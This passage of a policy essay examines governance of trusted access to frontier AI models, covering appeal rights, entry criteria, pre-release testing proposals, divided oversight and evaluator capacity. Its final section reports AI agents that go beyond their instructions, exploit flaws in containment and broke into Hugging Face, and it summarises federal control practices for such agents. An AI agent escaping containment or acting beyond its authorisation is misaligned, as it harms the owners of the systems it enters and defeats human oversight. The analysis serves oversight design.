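The Boston firm would be no better off under the US framework. If a developer proposed it as a trusted partner and it never got access, neither the developer nor the officials would have to tell it what had happened. Protect Democracy's failed request suggests that requesting the records wouldn't help, and the executive order gives the firm no right to sue.

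The Lisbon office could write to the European Commission, but the Commission can't order Anthropic to admit the firm. The AI Act lets companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products complain about its developer, but only for breaching the Act, and refusing a customer isn't a breach. An individual researcher might have a better chance under European data-protection law, which lets people contest some decisions that a computer makes alone. The refusal would have to affect the researcher seriously enough to qualify.

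The firm would have its strongest rights if it applied for an ordinary export licence. Suppose it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell its intrusion tool to a foreign police force. Officials who intend to refuse must first write to the firm, stating the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. The firm then has 20 days to respond. If the refusal becomes final, the firm has 45 days to appeal to a senior official in the department.

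The appeal process is far from perfect, since the official who hears the appeal belongs to the department that refused the licence, and Congress has kept most such decisions out of the ordinary courts. But officials give reasons for decisions about weapons parts and surveillance equipment, so sensitive subject matter is a poor excuse for giving an applicant none.

The same department gave Anthropic none of these protections on 12 June. The department's letter took effect at once, and Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". An emergency can justify acting before explaining, but after a few days the department could have followed something like its ordinary procedure, with written reasons and a chance to reply.

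### Who should write the entry rules

Most reform proposals concern the testing of models. Only a few deal with who should be allowed to use them.

RUSI wants developers and governments to agree on shared standards. It objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, because the phrase doesn't specify what a partner may do with a model. It would replace such labels with defined levels of access and apply ordinary security principles to them, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. Those principles raise the question of whether the executive order's 30-day period is the shortest a cyber review requires or merely what the two sides could agree on.

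Shared standards would also help developers resist pressure from officials. A company that has just lost its government contracts is in no position to refuse an official's request when it negotiates alone. If every developer followed the same published rule, the company could cite that rule as its reason for refusing.

One objection is that standards bodies are slow, which RUSI would address by agreeing a minimum standard first. Two others seem harder to answer. First, RUSI's suggested venues include the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies founded, and companies writing their own entry rules will tend to write ones that suit them. Second, shared rules could raise competition law problems. Singh's case against Project Glasswing was weak partly because she had no evidence that competitors had agreed to keep anyone out. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on common grounds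 for refusing customers, a refused firm could cite that agreement as evidence.

A public body could avoid both problems by writing the criteria itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) proposes this for trusted partners under the executive order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might, for example, admit any operator whose failure would cut off water to half a million people. A utility could then check whether it qualified, and could object if officials had admitted a smaller but better-connected one.

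Liu's second proposal is to bring outside assessors into the test that determines which models the order covers. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres, which private organisations run for the government under long-term contracts. Her examples include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under FedRAMP.

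The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would choose them, and it has been fighting Anthropic in court. One of Liu's candidates, the Software Engineering Institute, is part of Carnegie Mellon University, whose platform the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse uses to disclose flaws. The assessors would be well placed to notice a badly designed test, but they might be reluctant to challenge the government, their main customer.

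*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a more general scheme, with separate tiers for learning, for research and development, and for the most capable systems. Anybody could use the first tier anonymously. As capability rises, users would have to register and identify themselves, and at the top tier the provider would log all use and could withdraw access.

A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people use it (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

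T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small model might score 1 for capability but 3 for autonomy because it runs for days with authority to change a power company's settings, and it would go into the top tier. Using the highest score to set the tier stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous feature with harmless ones, but one badly judged score can then lock ordinary users out.

Toh and Jain want an independent body to define the tiers, because nobody checks developers who assign their own and legislation is slow and crude. But their formula classifies systems and doesn't choose between applicants. If two testing firms both wanted a top-tier model, the scheme would require only that each have a legitimate purpose, identify itself and have its use logged. This makes misuse easier to trace but gives no remedy to a firm that is denied access. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the strongest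 systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights regardless.

### Whether a bad test result should stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen when a government test finds a model dangerous. In early June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. The government could not block the release. According to the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would also write recent state safety laws, such as California's SB 53, into federal law.

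OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for using federal testing to help prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI preferred a civilian evaluator, while the White House had given the job to the NSA the same week.

Amodei went further on 10 June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposing mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, and the law would have to protect developers from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He modelled the proposal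 on aviation, where a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

If a test found that a new model could take over a company's network without human help, OpenAI's plan would have CAISI report the result, but the developer could still release the model the next day. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the release. OpenAI's plan therefore relies on the public or Congress to react to the report, which is a weak check now that CAISI no longer publishes its findings.

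Amodei's version has a real consequence, so it carries a greater risk of abuse. The June directive, issued two days after the essay, was a fair example of the danger. To guard against favouritism, developers would need safeguards they can enforce, such as written reasons, an appeal to someone outside the department and an expiry date for the block. Even the ordinary export procedure lacks such an appeal, which an American court or an independent tribunal could hear.

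Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted a different complaint, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Testing does have fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. Amodei's computing threshold should spare most small developers, but it measures danger poorly because better algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without much extra computing power. Toh and Jain would use computing power as a first indicator and rely mainly on direct tests of dangerous abilities.

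The executive order has already created a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which either plan would need. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that such a benchmark is the foundation for a compulsory review, even though the order disclaims any such review.

### Dividing the power to say no

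Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that any one institution can control AI, because developers, governments, investors and customers each influence it in different ways. A laboratory can publish who inside it has the power to stop a release. A legislature can attach conditions to a defence budget. A hospital can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't explain who checked its product. The researchers want each institution to act independently and monitor the others.

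In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic compared this with bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages beyond access: banks can't choose whether to pay them, they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and as a last resort they can stop an activity. They also cite Switzerland's regulator, which had broad powers and years of concerns about Credit Suisse but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

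Their rules for a supervisor would suit trusted access well. An emergency stop would last only a short time unless an independent body extended it, and anyone affected would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would record its decisions not to act. Its staff would declare their interests and wait before taking jobs at companies they had supervised. Had the first rule applied in June, officials could still have shut off Fable 5 within 90 minutes, but they would have needed the independent body's approval to keep it off for two weeks.

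Oversight of these programmes might be divided among several bodies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and an evaluation centre would test the models. A separate reviewer would hear appeals from refused applicants. A congressional committee would see the complete list of partners. The NSA could advise on attackers' methods, but an agency that wants a model for its own operations would not decide who else receives it.

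Dividing control in this way means that each body adds delay and can blame another when something goes wrong. A developer might also submit its model to the more lenient of two evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker". They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their argument rests on comparisons with banking, aviation and other fields, which provide good reasons for the design but no evidence that it would work for AI.

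### Whether openness helps attackers

The best objection to published criteria is that criminals could use them to work out how to gain access. A group planning a front company could learn from Anthropic's page which documents and qualifications to acquire, and start preparing today.

However, each item on the list takes time and money and leaves records, and investigators can check the names of certified testers. Keeping the list secret would waste the time of honest firms, which are far more numerous, and a patient group could still learn much of it by applying repeatedly. The objection to publishing is much stronger for the methods a developer uses to check the evidence. If OpenAI explained which signs of a forged passport its checks look for, forgers could fix exactly those signs. A sensible rule would have developers publish what an applicant must prove but keep their techniques for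 detecting lies secret. A refusal letter could likewise state that "the accreditation could not be confirmed" without describing the check.

Publishing participants' names is harder to judge, because attackers gain from knowing who holds a login to a restricted model or a list of unpatched flaws. Glasswing partners raised this worry, though nobody has shown that the published names helped the unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview. The added danger is probably small for Microsoft or JPMorganChase, which criminals attack constantly anyway, but a three-person testing firm could become a target only because its name was published.

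Developers could provide most of the public benefit of disclosure without naming participants. A developer could report every quarter how many organisations applied, how many it refused and on what grounds, broken down by sector, country and size. If officials had admitted a political party's committee as a trusted partner, a table with one entry under "political organisations" would reveal it. An independent auditor could inspect the full list in confidence and compare a sample of decisions with the published criteria. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that officials may classify the content of a record of a government decision but never its existence.

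Developers don't need to keep the end dates of restrictions secret. A developer could announce that it will review a restriction every six months and either lift it or publish a reason for keeping it. That interval fits AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, after which a restriction protects much less.

### Who could do the work

CAISI, on which OpenAI's plan depends, is short of money and stable leadership. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned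 after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has been acting director since.

If a skilled evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 of them for a year. They have to assess several leading developers, which now release major models within months of one another. The work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that checking only an AI agent's final answer can hide a serious mistake made on the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. For example, a cyber agent that broke into the wrong server before finding the right flaw would pass a test that checked only its answer.

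Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen, but the arrangement is a particular problem for trusted access because the White House also helps choose which companies receive models early.

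Private evaluators could add capacity, and both Amodei and Altman have promoted them. But AI companies can limit what these evaluators see and can stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems. One answer is that a public evaluator, if allowed to publish, can release results the developer dislikes without losing income.

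A federally funded research centre could pay enough to attract better staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, arguing that it can recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre would take time to set up, and Congress would have to fund it.

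Hearing appeals would be much cheaper than testing models. If 2,000 refused applicants appealed in a year and a reviewer could decide two cases a day, the work would take 1,000 working days, or about five people. They would need to understand company records and security qualifications, but few would need top-secret clearance or large amounts of computing power. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service does a comparable job for banking, resolving customers' complaints free of charge with funding from the firms. Developers could fund an appeals body in the same way, as long as none of them could choose its staff or cut its budget after losing a case.

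### What the October incident practices leave out

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that go beyond their instructions. According to a summary in National Law Review, the document is the first federal guidance of its kind for companies that build or use such agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but can also apply to those that deploy them.

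The practices are based on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. An organisation should give an agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to stop it quickly. During an incident, it should preserve logs that the agent can't alter and have people verify the key facts. Before restarting, it should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the original failure. It should then notify anyone whose systems the agent entered.

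These steps closely fit the failures of 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN scientific panel, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. The new practices define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. A developer that recorded and investigated near-misses might have acted on the traffic in May, before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

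The definition of an incident covers only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, which excludes a large part of what can go wrong in a trusted-access programme. It applies if a testing firm's model strays from the hospital it is supposed to test into a neighbouring clinic's network. If a thief steals the firm's login and orders the model to attack the clinic, the attack falls outside the definition because the agent was following instructions, even though the clinic suffers the same harm. Existing rules on cyber incidents may apply, but the practices on AI incidents wouldn't call for a report about how the thief used the model.

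The ten practices, as National Law Review lists them, set out no duties for participants in trusted-access programmes or for developers towards those participants. They don't cover how quickly a firm should tell the developer about a stolen login, whether the developer should warn other participants, or who should contact the maintainer of software whose unpatched flaw appears in the stolen account's history.

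The last omission matters most, because the maintainer may be the only one able to protect the public and is the least likely to hear of the theft. Suppose the thief downloads reports on 40 unpatched flaws. The developer can cancel the login in minutes, but the reports remain useful to the thief until somebody fixes the code. Programmes could also require the participant to report a suspected theft within 24 hours. The developer would then have to identify from its logs which flaws the account had accessed and alert the maintainers, who would move those flaws to the front of the repair queue.

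Reports also need a suitable recipient. Once an organisation has met its legal duties, the practices encourage it to voluntarily share further details with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Both are reasonable recipients for reports about an unsafe agent. But a company may hesitate to tell the NSA about a theft that exposed unpatched flaws, because the agency sometimes keeps such flaws for its own use. CISA, whose job is defence, would be easier to trust with those reports.
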